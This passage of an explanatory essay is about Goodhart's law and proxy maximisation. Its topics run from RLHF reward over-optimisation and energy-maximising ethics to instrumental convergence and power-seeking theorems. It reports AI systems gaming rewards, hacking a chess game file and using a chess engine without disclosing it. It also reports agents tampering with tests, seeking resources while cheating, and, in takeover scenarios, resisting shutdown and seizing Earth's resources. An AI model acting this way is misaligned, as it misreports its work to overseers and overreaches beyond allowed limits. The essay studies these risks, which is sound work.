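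Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot find in advance the point at which a proxy stops tracking the value it stands for, and that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The first claim follows fairly easily, since the tails are made up of cases that hardly anyone has seen yet. The second rests on how narrow the conditions for a harmless result look in theory. Data on how large the errors of real proxies get would strengthen it, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list collecting such data as future work.

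### Why reward rises and then falls

An agent that learns by reinforcement changes its behaviour a little at a time in whatever direction raises its reward, rather than just picking from a list. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall in about a fifth of their experiments, and they explain this pattern with geometry.

Suppose a cleaning robot can scrub dirty floors or glide over clean ones with its brushes turning. The owner cares only about hours of scrubbing, but the reward counts every hour in which the brushes turn. Scrubbing uses two units of charge an hour, and gliding uses one. The battery holds six units, and the building has enough clean floor for four hours of gliding.

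| Stage of training | Scrubbing | Gliding | Reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Battery limit reached | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Highest reward | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 | 1 |

At first the robot does more scrubbing and more gliding, since both raise its reward equally. Once the battery is the limit, it can get more reward only by doing less of one and more of the other. An hour of scrubbing uses as much charge as two hours of gliding, so the robot stops scrubbing and glides until it runs out of clean floor.

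Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. The true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so each increases in a fixed direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, training improves both at first. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. With each further turn, the agent gains less of the proxy per step, and a turn that lowers the true reward becomes more likely. The danger therefore increases with optimisation pressure, and a proxy closer to the true reward is safer.

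It also explains why the fall does not always happen. If gliding used more charge than scrubbing, the robot would have learned to scrub all day from the same faulty reward. Whether the flaw in the reward does any damage depends on the limits of the battery and the building, so a designer cannot tell by looking only at the reward.

### Training language models on predicted approval

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement.

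In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it.

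For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. Any curve of this form peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain is entirely lost. The gold score therefore falls over a longer distance than it rises, and a developer who watches only the proxy score would not know whether the gold score was rising or falling.

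Later work has found the same curve in other settings. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) still found that the old formula fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

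*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a bonus for varied behaviour on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At the higher of two learning rates, all three quickly over-optimised, however large the bonus was. The 2.8-billion model was the least stable, but that could be chance because each result came from a single run.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore could not use their results to work out how much optimisation a given set of comparisons can support. None of these experiments measures harm to people directly, since a gold-standard model and GPT-4 are themselves proxies for human judgement.

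### When nobody asks for a single number

The systems so far each had one score to raise. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models several objectives at once and reported the reward for each separately, with no overall total. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At each step the model read the current state and the whole history, then replied with one or two numbers.

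In one simulation, a language model had to keep two quantities close to 100, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. Both drifted at random, and the model could add to either but not subtract. GPT-4o mini often managed this for a while, then started adding to one quantity regardless of the penalties. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show, it was adding 325 units in a single step by the end, and the quantity finished 10,978 above its target.

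Another simulation let the model divide ten units per step between two totals. Returns diminished as each total grew, and the model lost points when the totals were unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits such as 4 and 6. From the eleventh step on, it gave all ten units to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By the paper's formulas, the run earned about 254 points for growth and lost about 21,400 in penalties. If the model had levelled the totals in the first step and split the units evenly after that, it would have earned about 337 points with no penalties. A hint in the instructions that balance was needed improved the results, but the failures still occurred.

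The rewards were accurate and the behaviour that scored best was also the behaviour the researchers wanted, so these failures are not cases of Goodhart's law. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models resemble "runaway optimisers", but one of their own hypotheses is that a language model tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in its recent answers. The additions in the extreme run went 310, 315, 320, 325, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than searching for reward. A model regulating someone's blood sugar could do harm in either case, but the cause affects the remedy, since a better reward would not help a model that has stopped responding to rewards.

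The paper's extracts illustrate types of failure, and it gives no overall failure rates. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to regulate. Both are now old, and the results may not apply to stronger models. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that more capable agents generally kept to their goals better. All the agents it tested drifted further after working longer on a means to their goal, and a strongly worded statement of the goal reduced the drift.

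### Cheating or misunderstanding

*Reward hacking* means that an AI system scores well on its reward in a way its designers did not intend, as the boat did when it circled the lagoon. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which gathers 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from public posts by users. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking, and 45 as tampering with tests. Overeagerness was far more common, with 1,566 reports. About 3% of all the incidents were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because we don't know how many tasks went well.

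Controlled tests can measure how often a system games its objective, but they raise the question of how the system interpreted the task. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) instructed language models to win against a chess engine. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the game without being prompted to do so. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. Some readers objected that editing a game file is innocent in many situations and that the instructions had not ruled it out.

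In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (November 2026), Minh Hoang tested that objection by repeating a later version of the chess experiment with OpenAI's Astra model. Astra was told that this was an evaluation of its ability to play chess and that only a win would score. It could access Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

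Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which required the judgements to come from the model's own thinking but did not forbid the engine. Astra read the definition at the start of all five games, never used the engine, and lost every time. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of the five honest games all falling in that group would have been 1 in 53,130. But five games are too few to show that the problem has gone, because a model that still used the engine in four games out of ten would avoid it five times in a row about 8% of the time.

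Minh Hoang tried 41 versions three times each to find the shortest wording that worked, then ran the five most promising another ten times. The fresh runs were a sensible precaution against regressional error, since the best of 41 versions will have done well partly by luck.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
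| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Most of the engine use in this experiment therefore depended on a few ambiguous words. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools can reasonably count the tools available to it as part of its ability. On this reading, Astra failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly breaking one.

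A commenter on the post replied that a system is dangerous if it needs such exact instructions. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and watch what happened, but someone using an AI system for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. As an example of an agent doing something its instructions had not technically forbidden, the commenter cited the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter seems right about the risk, because every practical goal leaves things unstated, and ambiguity is a common reason that a measure fails to match the value it stands for.

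The table is weaker evidence that Astra misunderstood the task than it appears. Astra may have known that using the engine was against the spirit of the test, but given that little weight until the instructions drew attention to it. It didn't mention the engine in any of the 20 games, which is consistent with this explanation but also with Astra seeing nothing worth reporting. Asking Astra before each game whether the original instructions allowed an engine would help distinguish between these explanations.

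## Energy as the thing to maximise

People's goals can be as ambiguous as their instructions to AI systems. The total amount of energy never changes, so a society that wants to maximise energy must first say what it wants more of. Energy only changes form, and each change spreads some of it out as heat that can no longer do work. *Free energy* is the part that can still do work, and *entropy* is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out.

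Writers who treat energy as the supreme goal have meant at least three different quantities. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted efficiency, the share of energy that does something useful. The American scientist Alfred Lotka and the ecologist Howard Odum were interested in power, which is energy per second, and Odum counted only useful power. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, want civilisation to capture and use as much free energy as it can.

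A simple circuit shows that maximising power conflicts with maximising efficiency. A battery supplies 10 volts and has an internal resistance of 1 ohm, so some of its energy always warms the battery. When it powers a lamp with a resistance of R ohms, the current is 10/(1 + R) amps. The lamp receives 100R/(1 + R)² watts, and the efficiency, the share of the energy that reaches the lamp, is R/(1 + R).

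| Resistance of the lamp | Free energy used up | Useful power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (a bare wire) | 100 watts | 0 watts | 0% |
| 1 ohm | 50 watts | 25 watts | 50% |
| 9 ohms | 10 watts | 9 watts | 90% |
| 99 ohms | 1 watt | 0.99 watts | 99% |

When a battery powers a lamp whose resistance is R times the battery's internal resistance, the power reaching the lamp is 25 − 25(1 − R)²/(1 + R)² watts. This is highest, at 25 watts, when R is 1. Efficiency, the share of the battery's power that reaches the lamp, keeps rising with R, but maximising it would produce a lamp that barely glows. Replacing the lamp with a bare wire would use up free energy fastest, but would only heat the battery.

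Some changes serve all three goals. Halving the battery's internal resistance would give the 1-ohm lamp 44 watts at 67% efficiency, and the battery would also use up more free energy per second. People have to choose between the goals only when they cannot improve the battery further.

### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Ostwald won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909 and spent much of his later life applying the physics of energy to law, education and morals. By about 1910 he had reduced his ethics to one command, which he called the energetic imperative: "Don't waste energy, use it." He started from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that free energy never comes back by itself once it has dispersed. Everything people do uses some of it. Ostwald concluded that all culture is an effort to put free energy to human purposes before it disperses, and he compared wasting it to the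 unforgivable sin of Christian theology.

The name of Wilhelm Ostwald's "energetic imperative", his rule against wasting energy, resembles that of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that could serve as a law for everyone. Ostwald thought Kant's rule was a special case of his own. He reasoned that unfair treatment provokes opposition, which wastes energy, so anyone who avoids waste will also be fair. He considered his rule superior because he read Kant's as covering only how people treat one another, whereas someone can waste energy alone.

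This argument makes fairness depend on whether the victims can resist. If a mining company takes land from a village that is too weak to object, hardly any energy goes into conflict, so the energetic imperative gives no reason to leave the village alone. The imperative also doesn't specify what energy should be used for. Ostwald answered that it should serve human purposes, but that makes energy an instrumental value, and the purposes have to come from somewhere other than physics.

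### Weber's tests

In *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, the sociologist Max Weber (1909) had already made a similar objection to an earlier book by Ostwald. Ostwald's book relied on the ratio of useful energy obtained to raw energy put in, which Weber's translators call the "goodness proportion". An oil lamp scores 2% and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle 10%. Ostwald thought that a legal order that stops people fighting improves the ratio in the same way. Weber applied the ratio to one case after another to see whether Ostwald could accept the results.

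Weber's first case was the mechanical loom. He saw no reason to expect factory cloth to take less energy per piece than hand-woven cloth, once all the energy used for each is counted, including the part of the coal's energy that escapes as heat. Mill owners changed looms because of costs, which do not rise and fall with energy use.

He added that human muscle converts energy far better than any generator ever could. Engineers have since proved him wrong. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of its energy into work, while the best gas-fired power stations turn about 60% of theirs into electricity. But he also predicted that a device for turning sunlight directly into electricity might be much less efficient than a coal-fired steam engine and still beat it commercially. Ordinary solar panels convert a little over a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them, less than a good coal-fired station gets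 from coal, but they are now among the cheapest sources of electricity, partly because the sunlight they fail to convert is free.

Weber's next example was a finely made table. Craftsmen put a great deal of energy into it, yet it contains no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size. By Ostwald's ratio, the work that makes the table beautiful is a loss. Weber joked that a painter who followed the rule would fill the canvas with explosions and sea battles, to show as much energy conversion per square metre as possible. That is unfair to Ostwald, whose ratio concerns the energy that goes into a painting, not the energy in the scene. Weber's other remark is harder to answer. He said that by this rule the prize should go to whoever paints fastest, and cheaper ways of making paint should count as progress in art.

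Judging punishments by energy use would favour brutal ones. It would mean adding up the energy needed to build prison walls, catch prisoners and feed guards, then choosing the penalty that keeps order with the least energy. Hanging and flogging use very little. Ostwald had recommended castration for people with an instinct to murder, and Weber pointed out that hanging them would use less energy. Because Ostwald also wanted to preserve offenders' ability to work, Weber mockingly proposed hanging the pensioners and historians among them and only flogging the chemists.

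Ostwald can accept these conclusions, or he can reject them and admit that he was judging by something other than energy. He conceded at the start of his book that he was treating only one side of culture. That is a reasonable position, but it makes energy one consideration among several, and we cannot use his ratio to decide how much the others matter.

Adding more terms to the formula would not help. The Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, who influenced Ostwald, multiplied each person's usable energy by a coefficient for how useful it was to society. Weber objected that each coefficient is a value judgement, not that the formula was too simple or that some coefficients were impossible to measure. He remarked that he and Solvay "must have, for example, totally different coefficients!", a disagreement that physics cannot settle.

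Weber called any attempt to derive value judgements from scientific facts "naturalism". He still thought economists should study the physical and chemical side of production. If two lamps give the same light at the same price, Ostwald's ratio is a good reason to buy the more efficient one.

### Lotka and Odum on useful power

Lotka asked the scientific question of what evolution does. In 1922 he concluded that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living systems, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". As Bettencourt summarises Lotka's argument in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, every organism needs available energy from its surroundings, and organisms that can harvest more of it than others will sustain larger numbers of their kind.

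*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) explains that Lotka expected the flow of energy to increase only while there was unused matter and energy to take. Where energy is scarce, he thought the organisms that use it most economically would have the advantage. Natural selection could therefore favour either of two columns in the battery table, depending on how scarce energy is.

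Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed the idea in 1955 using a rope over a pulley, with a basket at each end. Rocks in one basket fall and lift coal in the other. If the rocks are far heavier than the coal, the coal rises quickly, but each trip lifts little coal and most of the energy becomes heat when the rocks hit the ground. If the two weights are nearly equal, each trip lifts a lot of coal very slowly. The baskets do the most useful work per minute when the rocks weigh about twice as much as the coal and about half the energy is lost, just as the battery delivers the most power at 50% efficiency. Odum came to believe that the systems that last, from forests to economies, work near this peak. Hall and McWhirter report that he never really tested this and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible.

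The advice he drew from the principle changed with the supply of fuel. In the 1960s, when fossil fuels were plentiful, he thought the United States should keep competing to burn them, because more frugal societies would be overtaken. Near the end of his life he expected shortages to favour efficient societies, and he recommended spending on education and on infrastructure that needs little energy. The principle could support either policy, so it was more a forecast of which societies would win than an account of what was worth having. Hall and McWhirter accept that brutal wars and the exploitation of other people also appear to have been selected for.

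### The accelerationist argument

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the launch of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a tweet of May 2022 by someone using the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Life began through *dissipative adaptation*, a process studied by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings.
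2. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this process. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because intelligent organisms are better at finding resources.
4. Companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.
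5. Competition among many different approaches adapts better than central control.
6. People should therefore help the process along. They should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, which will spread beyond the solar system and eventually run on something other than biology.

The first two steps are physics and the last is ethics. Many economists would accept the fourth and fifth steps without relying on any of the physics.

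### What the physics supports

England's work starts from a result about how likely a process is to run in reverse. A billiard ball rolls to a stop because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the ball to retrace its path, that heat would have to turn back into the ball's motion, which is extremely unlikely. More precisely, if a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T (measured in units of energy), the process is e^(Q/T) times as likely as its exact reversal.

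Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, use this result to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, for a system that some outside force keeps pushing:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln P(return) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as a given outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. P(return) is the chance of going back to the start, which is higher when there are fewer barriers on the way. Ψ is the average heat that the system releases on the way to the outcome, and Φ reflects how much that heat varies. All else being equal, an outcome is more likely when the system reliably releases a lot of heat in reaching it.

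In one of their examples, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows with a barrier on each side. An outside force makes the left-hand hollow and its barrier rise and fall together. The particle usually hops left when the barrier is low, and it releases heat as it drops into the lowered hollow, while a hop to the right releases none. If the barriers are normally ten times as high as the typical thermal energy, the particle is on average about 27 times as likely to go left.

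The second step of the accelerationist argument is a much stronger claim than this. Heat is only one of four terms in the equation, and Perunov and colleagues state that a path is not likely merely because it releases the most heat on average. Ψ covers only the heat released while an outcome forms, so the equation does not imply that matter will settle into whatever form uses the most energy afterwards. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) adds that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same start.

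The online essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and examines what it predicts. Its first case is a tree on a sealed plot of soil that only light and heat can enter or leave. The tree captures sunlight, uses it and gives it off as heat, but bare soil also turns sunlight into heat at much the same rate, so the heat term does little to explain why a tree would be there. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth, and nothing lives there. The theory also requires an outside source of work, such as the Sun, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none.

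Life is a poor way to produce entropy. By the essay's calculation, throwing bacteria's food into a black hole would create far more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it and multiply. An entropy maximiser with access to a black hole would therefore throw civilisation into it, a larger-scale version of the bare wire in the battery table.

Accelerationists do not want that, and the *Notes* also describe converting free energy into "utility". But this puts them in the same position as Ostwald. If their goal is to use up free energy, they have to accept the black hole. If it is utility, energy is only a means, and they still have to say what counts as utility and for whom.

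### From what nature favours to what is good

Even if the physics were right, it would not show that anyone should help the process along. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to accelerate, the universe's preference is not very strong, and they need some other reason to go along with it.

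A defender could reply that values evolve too, and that cultures whose values encourage growth will outlast the others, so most people will eventually value growth. This may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't show that those people will be right. A culture can also spread by conquering its neighbours, and its success would not justify the conquests.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also moves from a claim about nature to a claim about value. It describes growth in complexity as one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and rejects any halt to the growth of AI. But Zhu and Zhu also want to limit that growth so that waste heat from computing and the rest of the economy never exceeds what Earth can lose to space. Physics cannot be the reason both to grow and to stop growing. They want a limit because they want civilisation to survive, which is a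 much better reason for building things than an imperative of the universe.

### Variety, markets and conscious successors

The movement argues better when it defends variety. Beff Jezos argues that central planners see only part of a society, rely on simple models of it, and spread their mistakes to everyone below them. A market, he argues, lets many people try different things and keep what works. The *Notes* support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, so selection cannot improve a population whose members are all equally fit.

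This is a good reason to distrust the electricity council and any other body that steers a whole society by one number, and just as good a reason not to steer civilisation by energy use. People can trade without agreeing on a final value, and much of the benefit of variety comes from their having different values.

Fisher's theorem is about fitness, though, and what succeeds in competition may not be good for people. If nobody pays for quiet, a market can neglect a quiet river for the same reason the council did. Selection also tends to use up the variety it depends on, because less successful versions disappear. Someone who takes the theorem seriously may therefore want rules that stop one company from absorbing all its rivals. Trial and error works only when people survive the errors, so the case for free experiment is weaker for technologies that could harm everyone at once.

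The *Notes* also try to answer the worry that AI successors might be "zombies", meaning intelligent but not conscious. Yudkowsky describes such a future in his example of discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Beff Jezos suggests that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence becomes complex enough, and that conscious minds would outcompete zombies.

This holds only if consciousness does something useful that an unconscious system could not do as efficiently, and the *Notes* offer no evidence that it does. Even if conscious minds would win in the end, zombies would only have to outcompete human beings to replace them, and there might be no conscious AI at the time to stop the zombies. A conscious successor could also be miserable, so consciousness alone would not be enough to make the future good.

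### What more energy has done for people

The strongest case for energy is historical and doesn't depend on a cosmic principle. Hall and McWhirter estimate that fossil fuel use has grown nearly 800-fold since 1750, and argue that this growth made the enormous expansion of populations and economies possible. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives figures for world energy use of about 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022. The population grew about eightfold in that time, so the average person now has nearly four times as much energy. Life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. Vaccines, sanitation and better farming account for much of that gain, but people need energy to make fertiliser, pump clean water and keep vaccines cold.

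The benefits of using more energy level off. In poor countries, higher energy use usually goes with large gains in life expectancy and infant survival. Among rich countries, life expectancy is not generally higher in those that use the most energy. A person with no electricity gains far more from an extra gigajoule than someone with a heated swimming pool.

A plateau shows that a country's total energy use becomes a poor proxy for its people's welfare once their basic needs are met. It does not prove that further energy is worthless. Some measures of welfare have a ceiling; infant survival, for example, cannot exceed 100%. Extra energy might also support research that eventually raises life expectancy everywhere, which a comparison between countries would miss.

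### The Kardashev scale and the heat limit

People who imagine far higher energy use often measure it on a scale proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses all the power available to its planet, Type II all the power of its star, and Type III all the power of its galaxy. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) points out that Kardashev wanted to estimate how powerful a signal another civilisation could send across space. He assumed that energy use would keep growing by 1% a year, but he was not describing how well anyone would live. Humanity now uses about one five-hundredth of the Type I amount. Of the paper's ten detailed scenarios for the next thousand years, only one passes Type I, and two use less energy than today.

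Waste heat would make it dangerous for a Type I civilisation to use its energy on Earth's surface. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether or not producing it releases carbon dioxide. This heat now adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. A Type I civilisation running on nuclear or fossil fuel would add about 20. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that would warm the surface by almost 6 °C, which they think could be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Energy use would reach that level in about 620 years if it grew by 1% a year, and in about 310 years at 2%.

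Balbi and Lingam also calculate that an Earth-like planet could stay habitable up to a level of 0.85 to 0.9 on a decimal version of the Kardashev scale, where Type I is 1 and humanity is now at about 0.73. This range looks like the result of a units error. A level of 0.9 would add only about 2 watts per square metre, less than greenhouse gases already add, and their formula gives a limit of nearly 1.2 when sunlight is measured in watts per square metre. Severe warming would come before 1.2, at around Type I.

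How soon this happens depends on the energy source. Solar panels use light that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so they add at most about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil fuel for the same energy. Moving industry into space would keep its heat away from Earth. But a maximiser that counted only energy would prefer either option only if it produced more energy.

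## Computation as the thing to maximise

A society that captured far more energy would probably use much of it to run computers. It might want computation as a means to ends such as designing medicines and forecasting storms, or it might think a universe full of computation good in itself. The best-known warnings concern computation as a means, because a machine could have reason to seek vast amounts of it even if its final goal had nothing to do with computers.

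### The machine that needed more computers

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better and acquiring resources.

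In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a program that is meant to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea only "possibly" to Minsky. In the version it describes, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and wipes out humanity in the process.

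The argument assumes a machine that always takes the action that best serves its final goal, in this case finding a proof. More computing power would improve its chance of success, as it would for a machine whose goal was to cure a disease. The machine must be clever enough to notice this and powerful enough to seize the computers and power stations it could use. Seizing them must also serve its goal better than alternatives such as buying computing time or thinking harder with what it has, and the goal must give no weight to the people in its way. If all of this is true, the machine will take the resources without malfunctioning or wishing anyone harm.

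Resources help with almost any goal. A million pounds and a team of tutors would help a student pass an exam, but very few students rob banks to pay for tutors, because robbery is wrong and usually fails. The disaster therefore depends at least as much on the machine's power and its other values as on instrumental convergence.

Bostrom's *paperclip maximiser* (2003) is an AI whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. That goal has no limit, because one more paperclip always counts. A goal that seems to have an end, such as finding a proof, may lead to the same problem. Bostrom argues that even an AI with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips could never be perfectly certain that it had counted correctly, so it could always raise its chance of success a little by building more equipment to check.

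Even a bounded goal, such as finding a proof, becomes unbounded when a machine maximises the probability of having achieved it. Suppose a proof checker misses one error in a million. A second, independent checker would reduce the chance of a missed error to one in a trillion, and a third to one in a quintillion. Most people would stop after one or two. A machine that maximised the probability of having a correct proof would build the next checker even if it had to demolish someone's house to make room, much as the electricity council had to build over the park for one megawatt-hour.

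### How Claude and a mathematician found the proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof after about a day of checking, and did not keep checking for a negligible gain in certainty.

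Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had been combining two different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related result depends on *multiplicity*, which means counting a zero several times and has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of √X transformations for a sum over numbers up to X, or a thousand transformations for numbers up to a million.

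Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof differs from other recent AI results because it seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the magazine's comparison with OpenAI, which released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) goes further and argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Nobody has tested that claim, and Claude clearly contributed a lot near the end.

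Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that it took at least a thousand times as much as the blogger's own, smaller project, which cost $1,300. At the same prices, the proof would have cost over a million dollars. Even if that guess is far too low, the proof would have used a negligible share of the world's computing power.

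An earlier attempt is better documented. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of a task. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. It then recommended that a human number theorist check the result.

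During that attempt, the staff member mostly sent encouraging messages such as "keep going". These seem to have helped Claude overcome its doubts, whereas Minsky's machine would not have needed encouragement.

### A warning sign without the disaster

People had said in advance that this result would be a sign of danger. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the process may soon produce some that is. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can reliably test, including building better AI.

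Others draw milder conclusions. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI is advancing quickly, but thinks it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before a broad ability to act in the world. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The problem may also have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI, replying that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people think.

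This disagreement is mostly about how soon a much more powerful agent will arrive. The proof is weaker evidence about what such an agent would do. It shows that people and an AI can finish a famously hard task without a takeover. It also counts against the assumptions that the problem needs planet-scale computing and that an AI able to solve it could also overpower humanity. But Minsky's machine pursues its goal without limit and can defeat everyone who resists. Claude worked on a bounded task, with people who decided when it was done, and nothing suggests that it could have seized the Earth's resources if it had tried.

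Not all AI agents are so restrained. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that groups of AI agents sought resources and internet access in the summer of 2026 while cheating on their tasks.

### Do most goals favour power?

Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is normal for capable agents. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues. Suppose, for example, that a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among several others. If every final state gets a random score, generated the same way, the highest score is equally likely to fall on any of them. So the more states the machine can reach by staying on, the more often staying on is best.

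| Final states the machine can reach by staying on | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% |

Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for decision problems with certain symmetries, where one choice keeps open all the options that another does, plus others.

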